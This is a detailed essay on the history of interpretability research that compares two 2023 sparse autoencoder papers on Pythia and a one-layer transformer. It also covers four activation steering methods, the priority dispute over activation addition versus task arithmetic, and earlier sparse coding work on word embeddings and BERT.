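Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They first tested whether the directions, or features, they had found meant anything. Because there were thousands, they used language models to help judge, following a procedure OpenAI researchers had developed called automated interpretability. GPT-4 reads five pieces of text on which a feature is strongly active and proposes an explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each token of ten other pieces, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

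Scores varied widely between features. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The team compared 150 features from each method, and the autoencoder's features scored well above the others on average. The alternatives were the model's own dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The autoencoder's advantage was clearest in the early layers. By layer 4 it only tied with independent component analysis, and in the last layer it did little better than any of the alternatives. The team suggested that features near the output are best explained by their effect on what the model writes, which the scoring procedure does not measure.

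Their second test did measure the effect on the model's output. In the indirect-object task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Alice and Bob, and stops just before naming the person Alice gives something to. The model should complete it with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on this sentence and on a copy with Vanessa in Bob's place. They then changed the features in the first run, a few at a time, to their values in the second, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. To get equally close, they needed fewer and smaller changes with the autoencoder's features than with the directions from PCA. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from having a trained dictionary.

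The edits could only get so close because the reconstructions were imperfect, and the improvement stopped earlier with sparser dictionaries. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is a considerable loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between.

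The method also worked less well on the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons inside each transformer layer. Many of the autoencoder's units there were dead, meaning they never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many directions as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to be scored. The team wanted an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than dimensions, but could not reliably get one in these layers.

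### What Anthropic found

Bricken and colleagues worked on this kind of layer, in the simplest transformer that has one. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activations and found that more data made the features "subjectively 'sharper'". They also put much of their effort into reviving dead units. At four points in training, they looked for units that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 units were still dead at the end, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

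They examined a few features in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Setting it to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers made the model write Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

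Because anyone can find a few good examples among 4,096 features, the team also rated a random sample. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from across the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if one looks only at the texts that activate them most. He scored each out of 14, based on how confident, specific and consistent an explanation he could give. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form even a hypothesis. Having a single rater from the team weakens the evidence, but the rating was blind and the gap is large.

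Features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests with Claude. In one version, Claude predicted which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, based on an explanation of it. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%.

One of Anthropic's controls complicates the automated scores in both papers. The team shuffled the weights of its transformer, so that the model no longer computed anything useful, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's on the automated test of predicting activity. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "file", which is easy to explain and predict. Jermyn's ratings favoured the real model, since his scale also considered the effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues had compared their features only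 with other directions in the same trained model, so their automated scores can't show how much of the meaning comes from the model and how much from the text. Their indirect-object result is better evidence on that point, because it depends on what the model does with the features.

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the features accounted for by replacing its activations with reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. The main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's benefit, and one with 131,072 directions preserved 94.5%. These percentages are hard to compare with the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40, because a bad reconstruction does more harm in the residual stream, which carries everything that later layers receive, than in an MLP layer, which makes only one contribution to that stream.

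The most interesting agreement between the papers is that both found one concept split among several features, which neither team had set out to look for. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature for apostrophes that didn't respond to some of them, and two others that covered different cases, such as the ones in "we'll" and "don't". Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and found it throughout their dictionaries.

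### How the set-ups differed

In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben went through the two methods point by point. The table combines his list with details from the papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | One-layer transformer made for the study |
| Parameters, not counting word embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000, by Huben's estimate |
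| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream (512 and 1,024 dimensions) | MLP layer (512 neurons) |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens according to Huben; 5 to 50 million in the paper | 8 billion tokens |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Offset on input and output | No | Yes |
| Dead units | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Judging features | Manual inspection; automated scores with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Blind human ratings; automated scores with Claude |
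| Testing effects on the model | Indirect-object task; switching features off | Switching features off; forcing them on |

Excluding word embeddings, even the smaller Pythia model that Cunningham and colleagues studied has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as Anthropic's model. But Anthropic, whose paper lists 24 authors, trained its autoencoders on several hundred times as much data. Cunningham and colleagues could finish a training run in under an hour on one graphics processor. Earlier in the project, Cunningham had appealed in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* for a few thousand dollars to pay for automated scoring, and OpenAI eventually provided credits.

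Some of the differences follow from the choice of layer. Cunningham and colleagues tied their weights because they expected the same direction to detect and represent a feature, and because tying halves the memory required. Tying did no harm in the residual stream, but they reported in an appendix that separate matrices kept more features alive in the MLP layers. Both teams therefore preferred separate matrices in the one part of the model they both tried. Conjecture had also used separate matrices on MLP layers, so Anthropic's set-up looks closer to the original report than that of the group Sharkey supervised. This is weak evidence of influence, because both are ordinary choices that a team could easily make without a precedent.

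### What each team acknowledged

Cunningham and colleagues introduced their method with the words "Building on Sharkey et al." and later added that the interim report had motivated their work. Sharkey was also a co-author of their paper. They cited *Toy Models of Superposition* for the underlying problem. They did not mention Anthropic's autoencoder project, which had no paper to cite yet, but they thanked Adam Jermyn, the rater in Anthropic's study, for feedback on earlier versions. A reader of the preprint would need to recognise his name to suspect that anyone else was working on the same thing.

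Anthropic published second and had more to acknowledge. In a parenthesis in the related work section, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", and that their own team had been exploring it only as one of several approaches. This generous and quite exact acknowledgment credits Conjecture with seeing which approach to concentrate on, without saying that Anthropic got the idea from Conjecture. It also agrees with what Hume had written at the time. The contributions statement describes some of the other approaches, including a long attempt to train models without superposition, which the team abandoned after finding that each neuron still had several meanings.

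Their account of Anthropic's own influence is less precise. They wrote that *Toy Models* had advocated dictionary learning and had "motivated a parallel investigation by our colleagues Cunningham et al.", which produced several interim reports before the preprint. Conjecture's report did start from *Toy Models*, so the influence was real. But Cunningham's group named Conjecture's report as its starting point, and their sentence includes that report, by a different team at a company, among the later group's interim reports. "Colleagues" is also a courtesy, since none of the five then worked at Anthropic. Cunningham did by the following May, when he was a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The account also contains a small factual error, since the model in Conjecture's report had six layers, not one.

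The acknowledgements show that each team had at least one reader from the other before it published, and that the teams had several readers in common. Bricken and colleagues thanked all of the other preprint's authors except Sharkey (Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart) for "detailed comments and feedback". Both teams also thanked Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing, three OpenAI researchers who had worked on automated interpretability.

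Anthropic's team also used the other group's results as evidence. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a one-layer model is a poor guide to larger ones, because its features act almost directly on the output. They cited the other group's work on multilayer models as a reason to think their own findings would apply to larger models. They noted that some of their features, including a German detector, matched ones Riggs had reported, and wrote that they had "been excited to see so many corroborating findings".

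Anthropic's researchers arranged a further check themselves by inviting outside comments, as they had with *Toy Models*. Neel Nanda contributed a replication, published in full as *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 units on a public one-layer model, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and concluded that the core results held up. His evidence that the features were interpretable was informal. He excluded the very rare ones, looked at the first eight of the rest, and could make sense of six.

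Some of Nanda's results were new. About 60% of his autoencoder's units were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, learned the same direction. He could not work out what it meant. One reader suggested that the units were slowly dying and had all converged on the direction that would make them activate as rarely as possible. Nanda found this fairly persuasive. He also investigated tied weights by measuring the similarity between each unit's encoder and decoder directions. The median was only 0.5, so an autoencoder learns different directions for the two when it is free to.

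Nanda had the authors' advice on training, so his replication was not fully independent. It was still useful, particularly because he released the autoencoders and a tutorial, which let other people examine the features themselves.

Readers still got the history wrong despite careful acknowledgements. In a later LessWrong review of Conjecture's report, one reader seems to have described the early work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that the report and the September preprint had both come out too early for that. The reader apologised and rewrote the review, which now describes the report as an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". This gives the report slightly too much credit, since Anthropic was already training its own autoencoders when the report appeared.

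### How far "independent" fits

"Independently" is too strong a word for how the groups behind the two papers of autumn 2023 came to the idea of using sparse autoencoders on language models, though Bricken and colleagues wrote that the interim reports had "independently investigated" the approach. Sharkey wrote the report that started one project and supervised the work that followed. Bricken commented on the same report and promoted the method in the other project. These researchers were reading each other's drafts, so this was not a multiple in Merton's sense, which requires people who don't know of each other's work.

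The previous winter is a better candidate for independent discovery. By the time Conjecture published, both it and Anthropic had started training autoencoders to undo superposition, and Hume's list of differences suggests that they had reached the idea in somewhat different ways. But both were following up a suggestion in the same Anthropic paper, and Bricken was in touch with both groups. It was probably a modest multiple discovery, in which two groups saw that the simplest available version of a known technique might be enough. Conjecture was the first to show publicly that it was enough, at least on artificial data.

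The experiments were much more independent than the idea. Cunningham and Riggs wrote their own code, as did Anthropic, and the teams studied different parts of different models. Conversations between authors can influence which experiments they run and how they describe the results, but not whether an apostrophe feature affects Pythia's predictions. Anyone who doubted in September 2023 that the features were real therefore had good reason to be less doubtful after the second paper came out in October.

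But the agreement between the two papers doesn't rule out mistakes that both teams made. They used the same kind of penalty, so both would underestimate coefficients in the same way. Their automated scores came from the same OpenAI procedure, which did badly in Anthropic's own control. As noted in Huben's comparison, both also used models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so a quirk of that collection could have produced similar features in both. Nanda's replication helps with this last problem because his model was trained on different data, a mixture of web pages and Python code. But he used the same kind of penalty, so his replication doesn't address the underestimated coefficients.

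In the comments under Conjecture's report, Sharkey wrote that "two parallel works" had used the method. "Parallel" is a better word than "independent" because it allows for a common starting point and for conversation along the way. He also estimated that his report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. At the low end, Anthropic would have reached the same point about three days later without him.

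## Activation steering and representation engineering: one method or several?

The steering papers are harder to compare than the autoencoder papers. The two autoencoder teams used the same name for nearly the same network, so nobody doubted that their results were about the same thing. Between May and December 2023, four groups published ways to change what a language model writes by adding vectors to its activations. The groups called their methods activation addition, inference-time intervention, representation engineering and contrastive activation addition, and each derived its vectors differently. If these ways of deriving vectors are interchangeable, the groups share the credit for one method. Soon after the first of the four methods was published, two academics questioned whether even that one was new.

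### Four recipes for a vector

All four groups change an activation h in the same way:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is the steering vector and the coefficient c sets how strongly to apply it. A negative c pushes the model in the opposite direction, towards hostility if v stands for friendliness.

Turner and co-authors computed v from a single pair of prompts. To make GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, more affectionate, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream just before layer 6, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. They then multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at the same layer while the model read "I hate you because". In the post's opening example, the unsteered model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The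 researchers disclosed that they had picked this example from 30 attempts, partly to avoid profanity, and the later ones from three.

Their vector is a short row of vectors, one for each token. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate" but keeps "Love" whole, so the researchers padded "Love" with a space to make the lengths match. Both prompts also begin with a start-of-text marker. Its activations are the same in both prompts, because they can't depend on later tokens, so they cancel in the subtraction. The edit therefore directly changes only the activations for "I" and "hate" in the prompt. It affects every later word indirectly, because the activations for later words depend on those two.

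It is unclear how much the subtraction contributed. One reader generated texts with "Love" alone and with "Love" minus "Hate", both at strength 5. Judging blind, the reader found the text from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the text from the pair more loving 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, but he had no experiment to cite.

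The paper that grew out of the post, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), measured the effect with a wedding vector. With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Steering also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and hardly worse at predicting others, so it had not simply damaged the model.

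Other attempts failed. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 write in French and didn't find one. A reader then found one using three Wikipedia sentences and their translations. The reader wrote versions of each sentence that switched from English to French at different points, subtracted the activations for the all-English sentence from those for each version, and added up the differences. With this vector, GPT-2 began to produce very bad French. Turner thought the result was promising but suspected that the vector, at the strength it needed, was overwriting most of what the model had stored at the positions where it was added.

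Kenneth Li and co-authors posted their preprint on inference-time intervention in June 2023, a few weeks after Turner's post. They worked on attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the head's activations. They selected the heads whose probes did well and pushed those heads' outputs in a "truthful" direction at every position in the text. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Although they used the probes to choose the heads, they found that the best direction to push in was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

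Representation engineering, which Zou and co-authors published in October, is a collection of techniques. In the basic one, the researcher writes many pairs of prompts, such as one asking the model to be honest and one asking it to be dishonest, and records the difference in the model's activations for each pair. Principal component analysis then finds the line along which these differences are largest. Another technique computes a new difference for every input, and a third fine-tunes the model until its activations move in the chosen direction. The group applied these techniques to concepts including honesty, emotion and power-seeking.

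In December, Nina Rimsky (who now publishes as Nina Panickssery) and co-authors took a plain average of the activation differences across many pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of an answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other with the letter of an answer that did not. They added the average to the activations of Meta's Llama 2 Chat at every position after the user's prompt. This changed the model's answers to new multiple-choice questions and its free-form writing, although large coefficients made the writing worse. Turner was a co-author, and they named the method contrastive activation addition in acknowledgement of the earlier one.

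| Method | Source of the vector | Where the researchers add it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (Turner) | One pair of prompts | Residual stream, first few tokens |
| Inference-time intervention (Li) | Averages over true and false statements | Selected attention heads, every position |
| Representation engineering (Zou) | Usually a principal component of many differences | Residual stream, usually several layers |
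| Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky) | Average difference over many pairs | Residual stream, every position after the prompt |

### One pair or many

To see how averaging helps, suppose activations have two dimensions, friendliness and formality, and a researcher writes three pairs of prompts meant to differ only in friendliness.

| Pair | Friendly prompt | Hostile prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
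| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 5) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is (2, 0), which is only friendliness. The first pair alone gives (2, 1), because its friendly prompt was also a little more formal. With c at 1.5, the averaged vector moves an activation of (0, 3) to (3, 3). The vector from the first pair moves it to (3, 4.5), so the text would become both friendlier and more formal. Averaging removes only chance differences, so if the friendly prompt were more formal in every pair, the average would include formality too.

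Pairing the prompts doesn't change the result. The friendly prompts average (3.33, 2.33) and the hostile ones average (1.33, 2.33), so subtracting the averages gives (2, 0) again. Li's averages over true and false statements and Rimsky's average over pairs are therefore the same calculation, applied to different parts of the model. Arditi and colleagues later used this calculation to find candidates for the refusal direction.

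Principal component analysis gives the same direction here. The squared differences add up to 12 for friendliness and 2 for formality, so the line along which they are largest is (1, 0). The researcher has to choose the length and sign, because the method doesn't set them. The two methods can give different directions when the data are messy. If the third pair had differed by (2, 9), the average would be (2, 3), but the principal line would run along about (0.23, 0.97), which is nearly all formality. One unusual pair can therefore distort a principal component more than an average, unless the researcher rescales the differences first.

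### The dispute of May 2023

When the critics commented on Turner's post, the other three papers did not exist yet. Hendrycks wanted a comparison with Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), who had introduced a similar kind of arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. The result is a task vector, written τ, which they could add to a model in any amount λ:

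τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

θ(new) = θ(original) + λτ

Here θ stands for all the model's weights. A positive λ adds the ability to do the task, and a negative one removes it. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic text and then subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Task arithmetic clearly resembles steering, and Turner's team had noticed. In an earlier post, they had steered a small network that looks for cheese in a maze by subtracting its activations without the cheese from those with it. The post described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of their technique and called the two complementary. Turner told the thread that he found the task vector work exciting. The team knew about the paper, and the argument was over how much they needed to say about it.

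Hendrycks asked whether the difference between task vectors and activation vectors was big, and said he didn't know. One commenter answered that it was, because activation vectors are orders of magnitude more efficient: they need only a short run on a few words, while task vectors require many training steps on a lot of data. Hendrycks accepted this but asked whether performance was worse. If one method changes activations and the other changes weights, he thought, readers deserved a fuller conceptual comparison or, preferably, experiments. A commenter who had defended the post agreed that testing both methods on something like toxicity was "a very sensible experiment" for a referee to request.

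Turner then added a paragraph to the post saying that task arithmetic needs fine-tuning and referring readers to a section on the advantages that activation additions have over it. When he quoted the paragraph again later in the thread, it said that activation additions "may have" those advantages. This small correction was fair, since nobody had compared the two methods directly.

The second critic, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley who had been one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, found the paragraph unhelpful. He wrote that he couldn't tell whether the post was "basically the same" as the task arithmetic paper, and that he currently assumed it was (LessWrong, *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*). Turner replied that the two were very different and offered to add a sentence saying that his team did not modify the weights. He also pointed out that the appendix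 cited 14 papers, and that he had written it with one of Steinhardt's complaints in mind. Steinhardt had said that he read little on LessWrong because most posts don't explain how they relate to earlier work, so he couldn't quickly tell whether they contained anything new.

Steinhardt then spent about an hour writing a longer answer. He called the post far more thorough than nearly everything else on the site and said he had meant his criticism for the moderators. He also thought Hendrycks had concentrated too much on the task arithmetic paper. He considered research on image models the closest comparison, and accepted that the post cited some of it. In the same comment, he called the post an adaptation of well-explored ideas. He listed questions he thought nobody had answered, including why it should matter whether one changes weights or activations, and whether anyone had tested this.

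Turner thanked Steinhardt and said the comment would probably improve the post and the coming paper. He had already restated his claim to novelty elsewhere in the thread, writing that activation additions had "jolted" him because they were a new way of interacting with a model, whereas fine-tuning was familiar and had been researched far more. But he also described activation engineering as "relatively new" and said he had found two papers, from 2022 and 2023, on steering language models by adding activation vectors. "Relatively new" is more accurate than the description in the post's headings, and Steinhardt would have had less to object to if the post had used it from the start.

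### From the post to the paper

The paper reached arXiv in August 2023 under a new title, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, which put the more careful of the post's two claims first. In *ActAdd*, a forum announcement, the team described the paper as a write-up of the GPT-2 work with "a few systematic tests" added. The abstract drew the same distinction as the title, between earlier researchers, who had learned their steering vectors, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, who computed theirs from pairs of prompts.

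The critics deserve little credit for that distinction, which was in the post from the beginning, though it is more prominent in the paper. The broader claim also remained. An early version of the paper ended by offering users "a novel form of interaction with language models", very close to the phrase Steinhardt had criticised. The five people thanked in its acknowledgements did not include either critic.

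A later version of the paper, still under the old title, reported that the method also worked on Llama-13B and GPT-J-6B. By 2024 the paper had its present title, which dropped "Without Optimization", and included experiments on LLaMA-3 and Meta's older OPT. It also described its contribution differently. The list of contributions began by saying that the authors "unify past literature on related topics to introduce activation engineering", and it did not claim that they were first to do anything.

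The related work discussion in the 2024 version begins with image models, where Steinhardt had seen the closest comparison. A table that includes Ilharco and colleagues sorts earlier methods by whether they change weights or activations and by how researchers obtain the vector. Steinhardt had used almost the same two distinctions when he argued that all these methods were variations on one idea. The authors may have taken his advice, as Turner had said they would, but anyone organising this literature might well arrive at the same table.

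The table also puts activation addition in the same cell as Li's method, under vectors computed from differences between prompt pairs. Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's group had developed its similar method "independently", and the dates support this. Li's preprint came out only weeks after the post, which was too little time for a group to start from the post, train probes on every head and evaluate the results. This is a better example of a multiple discovery in Merton's sense than anything in the autoencoder case. It may also explain the change of title, since "without optimization" no longer distinguished the paper from the most similar work once another group was also computing vectors directly.

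The remaining differences were modest. Li's group aimed only at truthfulness and needed dozens of examples, whereas Turner's pursued a range of goals with as few as two prompts. Li's group also added the vector at every position in the text.

Turner and colleagues wrote that representation engineering "also followed our work". It did come later, and they didn't say that Zou's group had taken anything from them. They acknowledged that Zou's group had developed a range of techniques, and distinguished their own work by noting that they had steered different models on different tasks. This distinction is surprisingly weak, since trying a method on another model, such as OPT, doesn't make the method new.

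Zou's group must have known about activation addition, because Hendrycks, a co-author of the representation engineering paper, had argued about the post at length five months before the paper came out. He could reply that the post contained nothing new, since he already knew of similar papers when it appeared, but by that argument the part of his own group's paper that uses the same addition wasn't new either.

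The 2024 version also includes a toxicity test, the setting in which people in the thread had hoped to see activation vectors compared with task vectors. The test used a sample of 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and Perspective, an automated rater, scored the continuations.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| OPT, best rival method | 0.122 | 56.6 |
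| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA-3, activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 |

Lower is better in both columns. Activation addition beat the six alternatives on OPT, a result the paper called state of the art. The improvement on the newer model is small, about 5%. Task arithmetic was not one of the six, and a footnote explains that the paper left out fine-tuning to focus on lighter methods. That limit was reasonable, but it excluded the experiment that people on both sides had asked for in 2023. Ilharco's 4.8% and 0.8% can't substitute for that experiment, since they come from a different model and a different measure.

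### Learned or averaged, weights or activations

Steinhardt's argument that these methods are all one idea depends on two claims, both of which readers can check with a little algebra. One is that averaging is roughly the same as one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training a network in small steps.

For a probe like Li's, this is exactly right. The usual linear probe learns a vector of weights w so that multiplying w by an activation gives a positive number for, say, friendly text and a negative one for hostile text. Suppose w starts at zero and the two sets of examples are the same size. If μ₊ and μ₋ are their average activations and η is the size of the step, then after one step of training:

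w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

With the three pairs above, w is (η/2, 0), which has the same direction as the averaged difference. Further training turns w towards the direction that best separates the two sets. That needn't be the best direction to add, for the same reason that an autoencoder's encoder and decoder can learn different directions for one feature. This fits Li's finding that the difference of averages steered better than the probe's weights.

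The claim fails for some of the earlier steering methods, such as the one Nishant Subramani and co-authors published in 2022. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model write a particular sentence. Each step of that training depends on what the later layers do with the vector, so even the first step can point in a quite different direction from an average. "Without optimization" therefore distinguished Turner's work from theirs, but much less from Li's.

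Steinhardt's other claim was that an idea which works on activations usually works on weights. For a vector added at every position, the two can be literally the same thing. Part of a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the output gives:

(Wx + b) + c·v = Wx + (b + c·v)

A developer could therefore add the scaled steering vector c·v to the bias once and ship the model with altered weights, and it would behave as if it were being steered all the time. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". Their procedure isn't quite equivalent to adding a bias, because it changes activations only at the first few tokens, while a bias acts on every token.

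The equivalence doesn't extend to task arithmetic, because fine-tuning changes the matrices too. Suppose it adds 1 to the top left entry of a two-by-two W. An input of (2, 0) then produces an output that is higher by (2, 0), while an input of (0, 3) produces the same output as before. A steering vector of (2, 0) would shift both outputs by (2, 0). The effect of a weight edit can therefore depend on the input, while a fixed steering vector has the same effect for every input, at least at the point where the researcher adds it. Turner was right that his method was very different from task arithmetic. The difference lies in what each edit can do to a model, but in the sentence he proposed adding, he said only that his team didn't change the weights.

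Researchers took longer to find out which method works better. *AxBench* (2025) reports a large comparison on two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Differences of averages did very well at a separate task, detecting whether a concept was present in a text. Turner and colleagues had found prompting to be one of the worst options, with a toxicity score of 0.200 on OPT. But OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so it is a poor test of prompting.

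*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that borrows from both sides of the 2023 thread. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. They used the difference to change traits such as sycophancy, and found that it often carried over to new situations better than activation steering did. Hendrycks was therefore right to ask about performance, since activation steering does seem to give some up, but neither comparison makes it less useful for trying an idea in a few minutes.

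Among the four groups of 2023, Li's and Rimsky's used the same method in different places, and Zou's basic technique is usually nearly equivalent. Turner's group used the same method with only one pair and applied it to fewer tokens. Using one pair made the method less reliable, but it also made the post surprising, since few people would have expected a model to keep writing sensible English after someone added the difference between two words to its internal state. The fine-tuning in representation engineering is a different method, and Li's way of choosing heads is a separate contribution that the others lack. None of the four groups has a strong claim to have invented the addition itself, which researchers had been using on image models since at least 2016.

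## How much was already in the older literature

Casper thought that AI safety researchers kept reinventing ideas from elsewhere in machine learning, and Steinhardt thought that activation steering adapted well-explored ideas. The closest predecessor of the sparse autoencoder work dates from 2021, when a group fitted a dictionary to a transformer's residual stream using nearly the same loss function as the later work. Activation steering has no predecessor that close, but researchers had published almost all of its components by 2022.

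### Sparse coding and word vectors

Sparse coding, the original form of dictionary learning, began as a theory of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns, only a few of which would need to be added together to rebuild any patch of a nature photograph. They found short edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to. In a 1997 follow-up they used more patterns than a patch has dimensions, the "overcomplete" case that interests anyone who believes in superposition.

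The later groups knew this history, and none of them presented dictionary learning itself as new. Conjecture cited the 1996 paper when it proposed the method, and Cunningham and colleagues cited the 1997 one, calling their task "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning".

Researchers had also applied sparse coding to language, starting with word embeddings. Manaal Faruqui and co-authors produced sparse, overcomplete versions of word vectors in 2015, and Anant Subramanian and co-authors used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors sparse in 2018. Also in 2018, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, and they used sparse coding to recover the meanings. Juexiao Zhang and co-authors did something similar in 2019. In an example from this line of work, the vector for "apple"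 is 0.22 of a direction for mobile devices and IT, 0.16 of one for fruit, 0.11 of one for organisms and 0.09 of one for desserts, with the remaining 0.42 spread over other directions.

Neither the decomposition nor the tool was new in 2022. But a word embedding is only a lookup table, so "apple" has the same vector in a recipe as in a phone review, and the table does no further computation that researchers could use to test what a direction does. A transformer's activations depend on the rest of the text, and later layers use them, which makes such tests possible.

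Bricken and colleagues cited all four word-embedding papers and wrote that their work "builds on a longer tradition", while Cunningham and colleagues cited none of them. Anthropic may also have had a more direct link to this tradition. Adly Templeton's *Word Equations* (2021) applied sparse coding to word embeddings. The second author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, a core contributor, is also named Adly Templeton, and the unusual name suggests they are the same person. The 2023 paper's paragraph on word embeddings doesn't mention *Word Equations*.

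### A dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method from word embeddings to a transformer. Olshausen, one of the inventors of sparse coding, was one of the four authors, and he and Yubei Chen had also worked on Zhang's paper. The fourth author was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The preprint came out in March 2021, about 18 months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, and a workshop published it that June. It also received press coverage in early April, when Synced (2021), an AI news site, described it as the work of "a Yann LeCun team", although Zeyu Yun and Chen were the joint first authors.

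The group studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They pooled activations from different layers and fitted one dictionary to all of them. Each layer only adds to the stream, so they expected a direction that appeared early to persist later on. They described each activation x as a sum of the directions in a dictionary D, in amounts c that could not be negative, and chose the amounts to minimise:

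½‖x − Dc‖² + α‖c‖₁

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the loss that both autoencoder teams used in 2023. An autoencoder computes c in one pass through the encoder, whereas Yun's group used FISTA, a 2009 algorithm that starts with a guess and improves it over many rounds. Each round subtracts the current reconstruction from the activation and takes the reading of the remainder for every direction. It then moves each coefficient by a fraction of its reading, lowers it slightly to account for the penalty, and sets any negative result to zero.

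Suppose the dictionary contains the two neighbouring directions from the autoencoder section, P at (1, 0) and Q at (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0), which contains only P. This example ignores the penalty and moves each coefficient by half its reading in each round. The first round gives 0.5 for P and 0.4 for Q, which together reconstruct (0.82, 0.24) and leave a remainder of (0.18, −0.24). The remainder's reading is 0.18 for P and 0 for Q, so in the second round only P rises, to 0.59. The coefficients are about 0.64 and 0.36 after three rounds and 0.94 and 0.06 after twenty, and they keep approaching the correct values of 1 and 0. A tied encoder would have given 1 and 0.8, with no further rounds to correct them. FISTA speeds up the process by adding momentum from one round to the next. Yun's group found that FISTA usually settled within 300 rounds and ran 1,000 to be safe.

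Once they had the coefficients for a batch of 200 activations, they adjusted the dictionary by one step to reduce the error, then moved to the next batch. They gave common words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. After 200,000 steps, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card, they had a dictionary of what they called transformer factors.

### What they found and how they checked it

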